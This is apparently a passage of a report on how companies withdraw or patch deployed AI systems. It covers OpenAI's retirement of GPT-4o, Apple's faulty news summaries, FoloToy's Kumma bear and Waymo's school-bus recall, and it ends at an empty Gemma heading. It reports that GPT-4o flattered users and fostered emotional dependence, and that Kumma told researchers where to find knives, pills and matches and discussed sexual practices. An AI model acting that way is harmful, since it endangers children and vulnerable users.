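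This patch targeted the conversations in which a flattering model could do the most harm, and people could still use GPT-4o for fiction or office work. In October, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", so some users may not have known that they were talking to a different one. Those who noticed often resented it, and demands to stop the switching became a regular part of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

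### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. OpenAI said it had since given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

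ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. The real number may well be lower, because OpenAI was counting daily use. If the percentage is of all users, it includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. OpenAI had also lowered the percentage by making GPT-5 the default.

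Subscribers got 15 days' notice. That was probably not the "plenty" Altman had promised, since OpenAI later gave users of GPT-4.5 and o3, two other old models in ChatGPT, 30 and 90 days respectively. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business and education customers kept GPT-4o for seven more weeks inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Software developers had even longer. The API dates in the table come from OpenAI's retirement lists.

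| Where people used GPT-4o | Notice | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free accounts | None | From 7 August 2025, as GPT-5 reached them |
| ChatGPT, paid accounts | 15 days | 13 February 2026 |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 91 days | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs, business and education accounts | At most 64 days | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of May 2024 | 184 days | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 92 days | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

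VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* has a misleading headline, because only the alias chatgpt-4o-latest left the API that month. But that alias was the one that mattered to ChatGPT's users, because it pointed to the version they knew. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a copy of that version that developers could pin. The newest version they could pin dated from November 2024. People who moved to the API after 17 February therefore got an older GPT-4o, from before the March 2025 update that Altman had also called too sycophantic.

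OpenAI did not reverse itself this time, although Wu found that the campaign's daily posts peaked around the February retirement. The company had fewer users to lose and a better replacement to offer, and it faced lawsuits over the model. Its announcement does not mention the lawsuits, so their influence on the decision is a guess.

### What users said they had lost

The campaign took its name, Keep4o, from a hashtag on X. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, made by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts using written rules. About 57,400 were clear enough to classify, and 40% of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done. A post could count towards two reasons.

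| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Users wanted access to GPT-4o in 42%, and compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%. Alternatives that users could move to were the main subject of just 2% of the posts that Wu could classify.

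An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers only the first wave. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read every one. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user called the loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Posts complaining of lost choice were more likely to mention rights, and Lai concluded that the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn private disappointment into collective protest.

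Neither study shows how the average GPT-4o user felt. People who post under a campaign's hashtag care most, and they post repeatedly. Wu's accounts averaged about ten posts each and Lai's about four. The percentages are shares of posts, so a few prolific accounts could shift them. Five language models and one person re-sorted a sample of 200 of the posts in Wu's study by reason and agreed fairly well, but nobody has checked the sorting by demand this way. I would trust the finding that people had several different reasons more than the exact order of the top five.

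### Evidence from companion services

Other companies have changed or closed chatbots that people treated as friends or partners. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The study measured daily expressions of distress in each service's Reddit communities and compared the levels after a change with those predicted from the earlier trend and unrelated communities. Across the events, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidality rose immediately. Several of these effects were larger when the change disrupted the relationship more or when the company did less to help users through it.

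The study measured what people wrote, so a rise in suicidal language does not necessarily mean a rise in suicide attempts. Distressed users may also post more after a change while contented ones stay quiet. The choice of events probably exaggerates the average effect too, because Do and colleagues included only changes that cut off access completely or had already drawn a documented negative reaction.

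Do and colleagues review smaller studies that help explain the distress. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Banks gathered accounts from 58 users, many of whom described the shutdown as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Replika users mourned after the company removed erotic role-play, even though the companion was still there. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a warning before an interaction with an AI ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached to the AI.

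### Whether attachment counts for or against withdrawal

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o believed it was doing them good and that OpenAI had no right to take it away without asking them. Some had also built their work around it. The academic Casey Fiesler, whom Willison cites, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who bring it their personal problems, but that suddenly losing its help may hurt someone who already relies on it for advice.

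Critics thought the model was unsafe for some of these same people. In August, shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that month it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Wu quotes a November post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, went further, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon.

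VentureBeat reports a stronger version of the criticism, that the campaign was evidence of the problem. On this view, people fought the model's retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities.

This argument is partly right, because a model that encourages dependence will tend to gain defenders, unlike one that gives wrong answers. But it goes too far if it treats every protest as a symptom of dependence, since people also protest when a company discontinues a good product. A sizeable minority of Lai's posts were about practical uses, and it is reasonable to object to a sudden, compulsory change whether or not the model was healthy for anyone. The campaign's posts also cannot show that GPT-4o was safe, because someone whose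 delusions it had encouraged might be among its warmest supporters, and someone it had badly harmed might not be posting at all.

### Retirement and emergency withdrawal

Both removals were retirements, and OpenAI did not present either as a response to danger. A company retiring a model picks the date for its own convenience and can move it at little risk. In an emergency withdrawal, the company or a government believes that each further day of use will do serious harm.

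The August removal felt like an emergency withdrawal to users because it came without notice and left them no choice, so it is fairly good evidence of the backlash a company should expect if it suddenly withdraws a popular chatbot model. It is much weaker evidence that the company would give in to it. OpenAI could easily restore GPT-4o because it had removed the model to simplify a menu. If it had told the public that the model was dangerous, bringing it back a day later would have been very hard to defend.

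Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days despite protests, but Anthropic was obeying a government order and the model was three days old. Character.AI, a companion service, is a closer comparison. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. According to Do and colleagues, the company acted under intense legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and some users found the loss very distressing. The company gave safety as its reason but still allowed weeks before the ban took full effect.

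Users' attachment to a model is most likely to delay its withdrawal when a fault seriously harms a few users and pleases many others. There is no single day on which such a model clearly becomes an emergency, so the company can always find a reason to wait. GPT-4o may have been such a case. OpenAI had acknowledged the weakness by early August 2025, yet paying users could still choose the model 190 days after its first removal. OpenAI's redirection of sensitive conversations may have prevented much of the harm in the meantime, but there is no public measurement of how well it worked.

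Giving notice can also harm people, because the flawed model stays in use longer. Suppose that 500,000 people use a model every day, that it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them daily, and that removing it suddenly would cause equally serious distress to one in 1,000. If 15 days' notice halved that distress, it would spare 250 people, but the model would harm 75 more, so the company should give notice. If the model harmed one in 10,000 daily, it would harm 750 people during those 15 days, and the company should switch it off at once. These numbers are invented, and a company would rarely know the real ones when it had to decide.

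A company could still reduce the distress of a sudden withdrawal by preparing for one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities for AI companions, found that no major platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with their companions should end. A company could write its explanation to users, build a way for them to export their conversations and arrange human support long before it knew which fault would force a withdrawal.

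## AI inside consumer devices: Apple's news summaries and a talking toy

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT at any time because the model ran on its own servers. A company that builds AI into a device may have to wait for each owner to install an update. Apple took about six weeks to release one after the BBC complained that iPhones were showing false news under the BBC's name, and phones without the update kept summarising news as before. Kumma, a talking teddy bear, got its answers from a model on a remote server, so its maker and the model's supplier could change what it said without changing the toy itself.

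### From the BBC's complaint to iOS 18.3

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes notification summaries, which combine several alerts from one app into a single sentence. The feature was optional and worked only on recent iPhones running iOS 18.1 or later.

In December 2024 Apple's news summary feature showed some readers a summary of BBC alerts that falsely claimed Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. Willison (2024) wrote about the complaint on 14 December in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, and also mentioned that the feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

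Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It then promised an update that would label AI-written summaries more clearly. Critics thought this was too little. A label would have left the errors in place, and readers would still have had to open the app to check whether a summary was true. After another error, in a summary of a Washington Post alert, Apple changed its plan and turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3.

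The table counts from 14 December, by which time the BBC had complained.

| Date | Event | Days since 14 December |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Apple first responds and promises clearer labels | At least 18 |
| 16 January | Test version of iOS 18.3 turns off news summaries | 33 |
| 27 January | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to everyone | 44 |

Apple seems to have spent most of the 44 days deciding what to do. In January it was still planning to label the summaries, so it took at most about two weeks to move from that plan to a test version without news summaries. The public release followed 11 days later.

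iOS 18.3 also put the remaining summaries in italics, added a warning about errors to the settings, and let owners turn off summaries for an app from the lock screen, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* describes. None of this repaired the model's tendency to get things wrong. The phone still summarised alerts from other apps, and a reader commented under the MacRumors article that the feature had left critical information out of summaries of personal messages.

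Phone owners lost very little when Apple turned off news summaries, because a headline is already a summary. Deciding when to bring them back was harder. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to wait until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that companies have no systematic way to guarantee this apart from human oversight. Nobody can check every summary on every phone, so the group's condition would in practice have kept the feature off permanently.

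Apple accepted more risk than that when it brought back news summaries with iOS 26 in September 2025, almost eight months after iOS 18.3. Owners could choose which kinds of app to include, and Apple warned them that a summary might change a headline's meaning. This gives readers a fair choice, but the BBC's name still appears beside any false headline, even if the BBC doesn't accept the risk.

### Whether Apple could have used a remote switch

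Willison believed that a small model on the phone, with about three billion weights, wrote the summaries. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, also describes models that run on the company's own servers. But each phone has its own copy of the small model and of the software that decides which alerts to summarise. iOS 18.3 changed that software only on phones whose owners installed the update.

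Running the model on the phone helps keep messages private. It probably also made the fault harder for Apple to detect, since the company would not ordinarily see the summaries. Journalists at the BBC and elsewhere found the errors by looking at their own phones.

Apple has not said whether it could have turned off the feature from a server, but it probably had no such switch ready. Silicon Republic quotes an Apple statement that tied both the suspension and the feature's return to software updates. Under that much public pressure, Apple would have had little reason to leave a working switch unused while it tested an update for 11 days.

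Apple could have built a remote switch for the summaries in advance. Before summarising an alert, the phone could check a short list, downloaded from Apple, of the kinds of app whose alerts it may summarise. Apple could then remove news apps from the list without replacing the model or the operating system. A phone has to be online to receive a news alert, so nearly every affected phone could have downloaded the new list within a day or so. A mistake in the list could disable a feature on millions of phones at once, but it would be easy to reverse.

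### How long the old version stayed in use

Apple's adoption figures give a rough idea of how many false summaries could still have appeared after the update. On 21 January 2025, about four months after iOS 18 came out, 76% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years were running it. If the share of these phones without iOS 18 had shrunk at a constant percentage rate, that share would have halved about every 62 days.

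At that pace, phones without iOS 18.3 would have produced as many news summaries after 27 January as all the phones together had produced in 89 days before that date, about twice the 44 days between the complaint and the update.

The true figure was probably lower, because people often put off a big new version of iOS for longer than a small update, and everyone with notification summaries had already installed at least iOS 18.1. If the share of phones without the update halved every two weeks instead, residual use would equal about 20 days of normal use. Even so, if one phone in 20 stayed on the old version for a year, those phones alone would account for 18 days.

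If the two-week figure is right, Apple would have avoided 26 days' worth of summaries by starting the same 11-day test of iOS 18.3 one week after the complaint. It would have avoided about 31 days' worth by deciding as slowly as it did but using a remote switch on 16 January. The slow decision and the slow delivery therefore did roughly equal damage. These figures count all news summaries because Apple has not published an error rate, and most of the summaries may have been accurate.

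### Why an update breaks add-ons for Apple's model

Since iOS 26, other companies' apps have been able to use Apple's on-device model. Developers could specialise it for a task by training an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour inside one app. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its training toolkit, because each toolkit version matches a particular version of the model.

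The adapters use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Training leaves the model's own weights, W, unchanged and learns two much smaller grids of numbers, A and B. When the app runs, the phone uses W + BA in place of W. For example, a 2,000 × 2,000 layer has 4 million weights. If B is 2,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 2,000, the adapter needs only 64,000 numbers for that layer, 1.6% as many. All the apps on a phone can therefore share one copy of the large model and add their own small adapters.

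An adapter, like a hosted fine-tune, suits only the weights it was trained on. Suppose the model gives a certain answer a score of 3, the app's developer wants a 5, and training produces an adapter that adds 2. If Apple then improves the model so that it gives the answer a 5 by itself, the old adapter would raise the score to 7. A real adapter makes many such adjustments, so its behavior with a changed model is hard to predict.

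According to Apple's documentation, as quoted by Crosley, a developer who writes about the system, each adapter works with only one version of Apple's model, and a mismatch causes an error. In August 2025 a developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that an adapter had stopped loading after a test version of macOS changed the model. The adapter carried a signature identifying the old model, and the developer asked whether a new toolkit from Apple was the only remedy.

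Unlike a hosted fine-tune, an old adapter cannot keep the old model running on an updated iPhone, so any correction Apple makes to the model reaches every app that uses it. However, an app can lose a feature until its developer trains a new adapter.

Training and testing a new adapter may take a while. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a simple task and more than 5,000 for a complex one, and tells developers to test each adapter's quality and safety. An adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, so developers have to put the different versions on a server and let each phone download the one it needs. They also have to keep the old adapters available for people who have not updated. The app can therefore keep working normally on a phone that still has the flawed model, so the owner has no particular reason to install the correction.

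From iOS 27, retraining is no longer an option. A developer who asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* for a version that worked with the new system was told that Apple had stopped supporting adapters. Developers can still give the model instructions or connect it to other software, which Apple already recommended trying first. But an app that depended on an adapter may work worse on an updated phone, or lose the feature that used it. Some users could have a reason to stay on iOS 26, where they would also miss later corrections to the model.

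### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold the Kumma bear on its website for $99. The bear sends a child's words over the internet to a language model on a remote server and speaks the answer aloud. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a web page.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found the fault by buying the toy and talking to it. Its report of 13 November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of Kumma and two other AI toys. On its default setting, Kumma told the researchers where to look for knives, pills and matches. In conversations that lasted up to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, the toy gave step-by-step instructions for lighting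 a match.

The sexual conversations are weaker evidence of what children heard. Adult researchers introduced the subject and kept asking about it, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. But a small child could easily ask where the matches are. The other two toys refused or deflected most such questions, although one also said where to find matches. Kumma's maker could evidently have done better with the technology available.

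OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitored its services for breaches of its rules, which require companies to protect minors. It had also acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. But Kumma was still on sale with GPT-4o as its default model when PIRG tested it.

OpenAI acted within about a day of the report's publication. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*, in Futurism, reports that OpenAI confirmed on Friday 14 November that it had suspended FoloToy's access to its models. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on 20 November, dates the suspension to "earlier this week". The Friday date is more likely, because CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) mentions a PIRG statement of 14 November that already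 reported the suspension.

FoloToy first promised to stop selling its Kumma bear, then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety review. Most of these steps did little or nothing for families who already had the bear.

| Date in November 2025 | Action | Likely effect on bears already sold |
|---|---|---|
| By 14 November | OpenAI suspends FoloToy's access | They lose OpenAI's models; other suppliers' models are unaffected |
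| About 14 November | FoloToy suspends sales | None |
| 24 or 25 November | FoloToy announces new safety rules on its servers and starts selling again | The new rules can reach them without any action by the owner |

OpenAI might not act as quickly against a more important customer. FoloToy was a small company, and the report involved children and sexual content. Landymore asks whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which it had announced a partnership that summer. Apple had a harder choice in one respect, because it had to switch off part of a product it was promoting heavily. Kumma used a remote model, which allowed a correction to reach the bears quickly but does not explain OpenAI's quick decision.

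### What happened to bears already in homes

FoloToy's statement, as quoted in Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale after explicit chatbot* (2025), mentions only a suspension of sales, though some news reports called the action a recall. About a week after the suspension, the website listed Kumma as "sold out", according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. A parent with a Kumma at home could not have learned from that label that anything was wrong with it.

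After OpenAI's suspension, those bears may have stopped answering, or FoloToy may have switched them to another supplier. Owners who had chosen Mistral's model, which had explained how to light a match, could presumably have kept using it. Some later reports say that Mistral's model also told users where to find knives and pills. PIRG's own report attributes those answers to GPT-4o, so the suspension should at least have stopped GPT-4o from giving them.

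FoloToy resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* dates the announcement to Monday 24 November, and Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* dates it to the Tuesday, so sales had stopped for about 10 or 11 days. FoloToy pointed out that it was the only one of the three toymakers to suspend sales voluntarily, which is to its credit, although PIRG had found much worse faults in its toy than in the others. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, thought a week seemed short but said what mattered was whether the bear behaved better.

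By 12 December, PIRG had reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). Harding does not say whether the group tested a bear from before the suspension. FoloToy had put its new rules on its servers, so older bears probably got them too, unless the rules covered only some of the AI models an owner could choose.

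### The limits of cutting off a toymaker

A supplier that cuts off a toymaker's access to its model cannot stop the toymaker from switching to another. According to FoloToy's website, which AFP checked on 27 November, Kumma was by then running on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. At about the same time, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the models owners could select included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. The two reports could both be right if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option, though the listing does not prove that GPT-5.1 worked.

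Changing the model can introduce a fault. The new model may refuse questions about matches but answer badly about medicines or strangers, so the toymaker has to repeat its safety tests after each change. Parents could also change the model themselves, so FoloToy needed to test every model it offered as well as the default.

Suppliers may not know which toys use their models. Harding reports that PIRG also tested a talking rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo, which advertised it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The rabbit talked about sexual fetishes, though in less detail than Kumma had. OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no requests from the company's web domain and was investigating. The advertisement may have been wrong, but if Alilo was using the model through another company, OpenAI would have to find that company's account before it could cut the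 rabbit off.

A remote connection also leaves a toy dependent on its maker's survival. Harding recalls the Moxie robot, which cost $800 and stopped talking to children when its maker, Embodied, went out of business in 2024. Parents had to explain the loss to children who had grown fond of it. A toymaker that needs to shut down a dangerous model could soften the loss for families by giving the toy a few safe, prewritten replies that work without the server.

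## Waymo's school-bus recall, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, owns every car that runs its driving software, so unlike Apple with its phones, it does not have to wait for customers to install an update. In November 2025 Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days to keep them from passing stopped school buses. Some of the updated cars still passed them, and a year later the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked.

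An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Driving past it then is a major traffic violation in all 50 states, according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

### How the fault arose

Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the cause was two parts of its software working badly together (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). One part kept Waymo's cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The other predicted what other road users meant to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

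The earliest case that Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. But Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before that. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district released video of 19 more, filmed between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

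Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. This number is not directly comparable with the schools' 25 cases, because some passes may not have led to a citation. But the August release could not have caused a case from May, so the cars probably passed buses for more than one reason, and Waymo's account covers only one.

### Eight weeks from the first known case to the last car

| Date | Event | Days since 22 September 2025 |
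|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First case that Waymo traced to the fault | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent update | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive the update | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
| 1 December | Austin issues its first citation after the update | 70 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |
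| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | 410 |

NHTSA acted on a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

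Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such incidents. The recall report does not give the day, so it is unclear whether they found it before or after NHTSA opened its investigation. Waymo took longer to decide on the update than to deliver it, as OpenAI did with its flattering update and Apple did with its news summaries. The decision took 38 days, and Waymo took six more to start installing the update and 12 to finish.

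Because Waymo installed the update in stages, some cars ran the old software until 17 November. Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, although it had only started installing the urgent one that day. Five of the 19 Austin violations came after that letter, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). All five happened by 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had the update yet.

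### What a recall means when one company owns the fleet

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which stayed in service. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer for repair, but Waymo's recall involved no owners or dealers. Every affected car had been running the new software for at least 23 days when Waymo filed the report on 10 December.

The recall therefore did not speed up the correction, but it did serve as a legal and public record. US law treats a dangerous software fault as a safety defect, and a manufacturer that has already repaired a defect still has to report it. Waymo may have needed reminding of this duty. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided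 to file one eight days later.

The report gave outsiders a cause, dates and a count of the cars. In October, NHTSA had estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the software, about a third below the report's count. The recall also committed Waymo to a specific remedy that NHTSA could later check. If the remedy proves inadequate, NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall.

### Violations after the update

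Waymo told the Austin district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem. Two weeks later, one of its cars received the district's 20th citation of the school year, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). By 23 January 2026, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's total had risen to nine by late January.

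The update probably helped. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before it and four or five in the nearly ten weeks after it, which is about a third of the earlier rate. The real improvement may have been smaller, because those weeks included the Christmas holidays and the numbers are low.

By then no car was running the old software, but the violations continued under the new version. If the update removed two-thirds of them, the cars would commit as many in 24 school weeks as they had in eight school weeks before the update. A company that counts only how many cars have received a patch would miss the remaining violations.

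One later case had a different cause from the fault in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

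An update that makes cars stay stopped could not have prevented this unless it also let them override an assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could train its assistants better, or program its cars to wait as long as they detect a stop arm. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to explain the assistants' role and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

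### The school district's request and Waymo's answer

On 20 November the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's letter described a Waymo car that had passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo refused the district's request. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to Wilkins. The district repeated its request on 4 December and again in January.

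Waymo defended its cars as safer than human drivers. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the general claim. Waymo also pointed out that none of the school-bus incidents had led to a collision.

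These figures are good evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole but weak evidence about school buses, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports a more specific claim from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who believed the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers "in this important area".

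Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. In the incident on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus too. The Austin district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, apparently per year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's two dozen in five months are about 0.6% of what that rate would produce over the same part of a nine-month school year. Its cars therefore did better than average only if they made up more than about 0.6% of the traffic that met stopped buses. That share seems high for one taxi service in a large city, although robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars do. Peña said that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide, but that figure does not show how they compare with other drivers in Austin.

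The comparison with human drivers also leaves out that a fault in Waymo's software can recur in any of its cars, while one careless driver endangers the children at a single stop. Pausing service in Austin at school times would have removed that risk there while engineers checked the fix. Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of business every school day, including both rush hours, and some passengers might have ended up in cars with worse drivers.

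### Fleets that can be grounded

A robotaxi operator can ground its whole fleet. General Motors' Cruise did so in October 2023, stopping driverless service across the United States days after California suspended its permits following an accident in San Francisco. Tesla also delivers some recall repairs remotely, as it did in the December 2023 recall of its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, but its customers own their cars and can put off the installation, as iPhone owners can. Grounding those cars until they were repaired would have stranded their owners, whereas a robotaxi passenger can call another taxi.

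Waymo has since grounded cars over other faults. In April 2026 it found that its cars might drive into flooded roads and lose control. It updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, while it was still developing a permanent repair, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Despite the temporary measures, two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta later in May, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

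In November 2026 Waymo also took its cars off all US freeways. California had barred them from its freeways after several entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was still working on a repair for that fault too. The company seems more willing to withdraw cars when it knows it has no complete fix. It believed it had one for the school-bus fault, so the district's request looked unnecessary to it even as new violations came in.

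### What federal investigators have found

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. The agency can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. The NTSB's preliminary report in March described the remote assistant's mistake but did not give a probable cause for the incidents as a whole.

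On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and opening one is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

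The fact that most violations came after the update does not mean they became more frequent, because NHTSA may have counted over a much longer period after the update than before it. As a hypothetical example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 32 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Closer scrutiny may also have led people to report incidents that would have gone unreported earlier.

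Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations miss any violation that no camera or police officer recorded, and schools were closed for part of that time. If the claim is right and citations are a fair guide to the cars' behaviour, Waymo took 12 days to get its first fix into every car and roughly another four months to stop the violations.

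## Google's Gemma, November 2025: removed from a website, still available to download

Waymo could change the software in all its cars because it owned them. Google had much less control over Gemma, its family of open-weight language models. In October 2025, a US senator complained that Gemma had invented a sexual allegation against her. Google took Gemma off one website within hours of the complaint becoming public, but developers could still reach a copy on Google's servers through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

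### The letter and the removal

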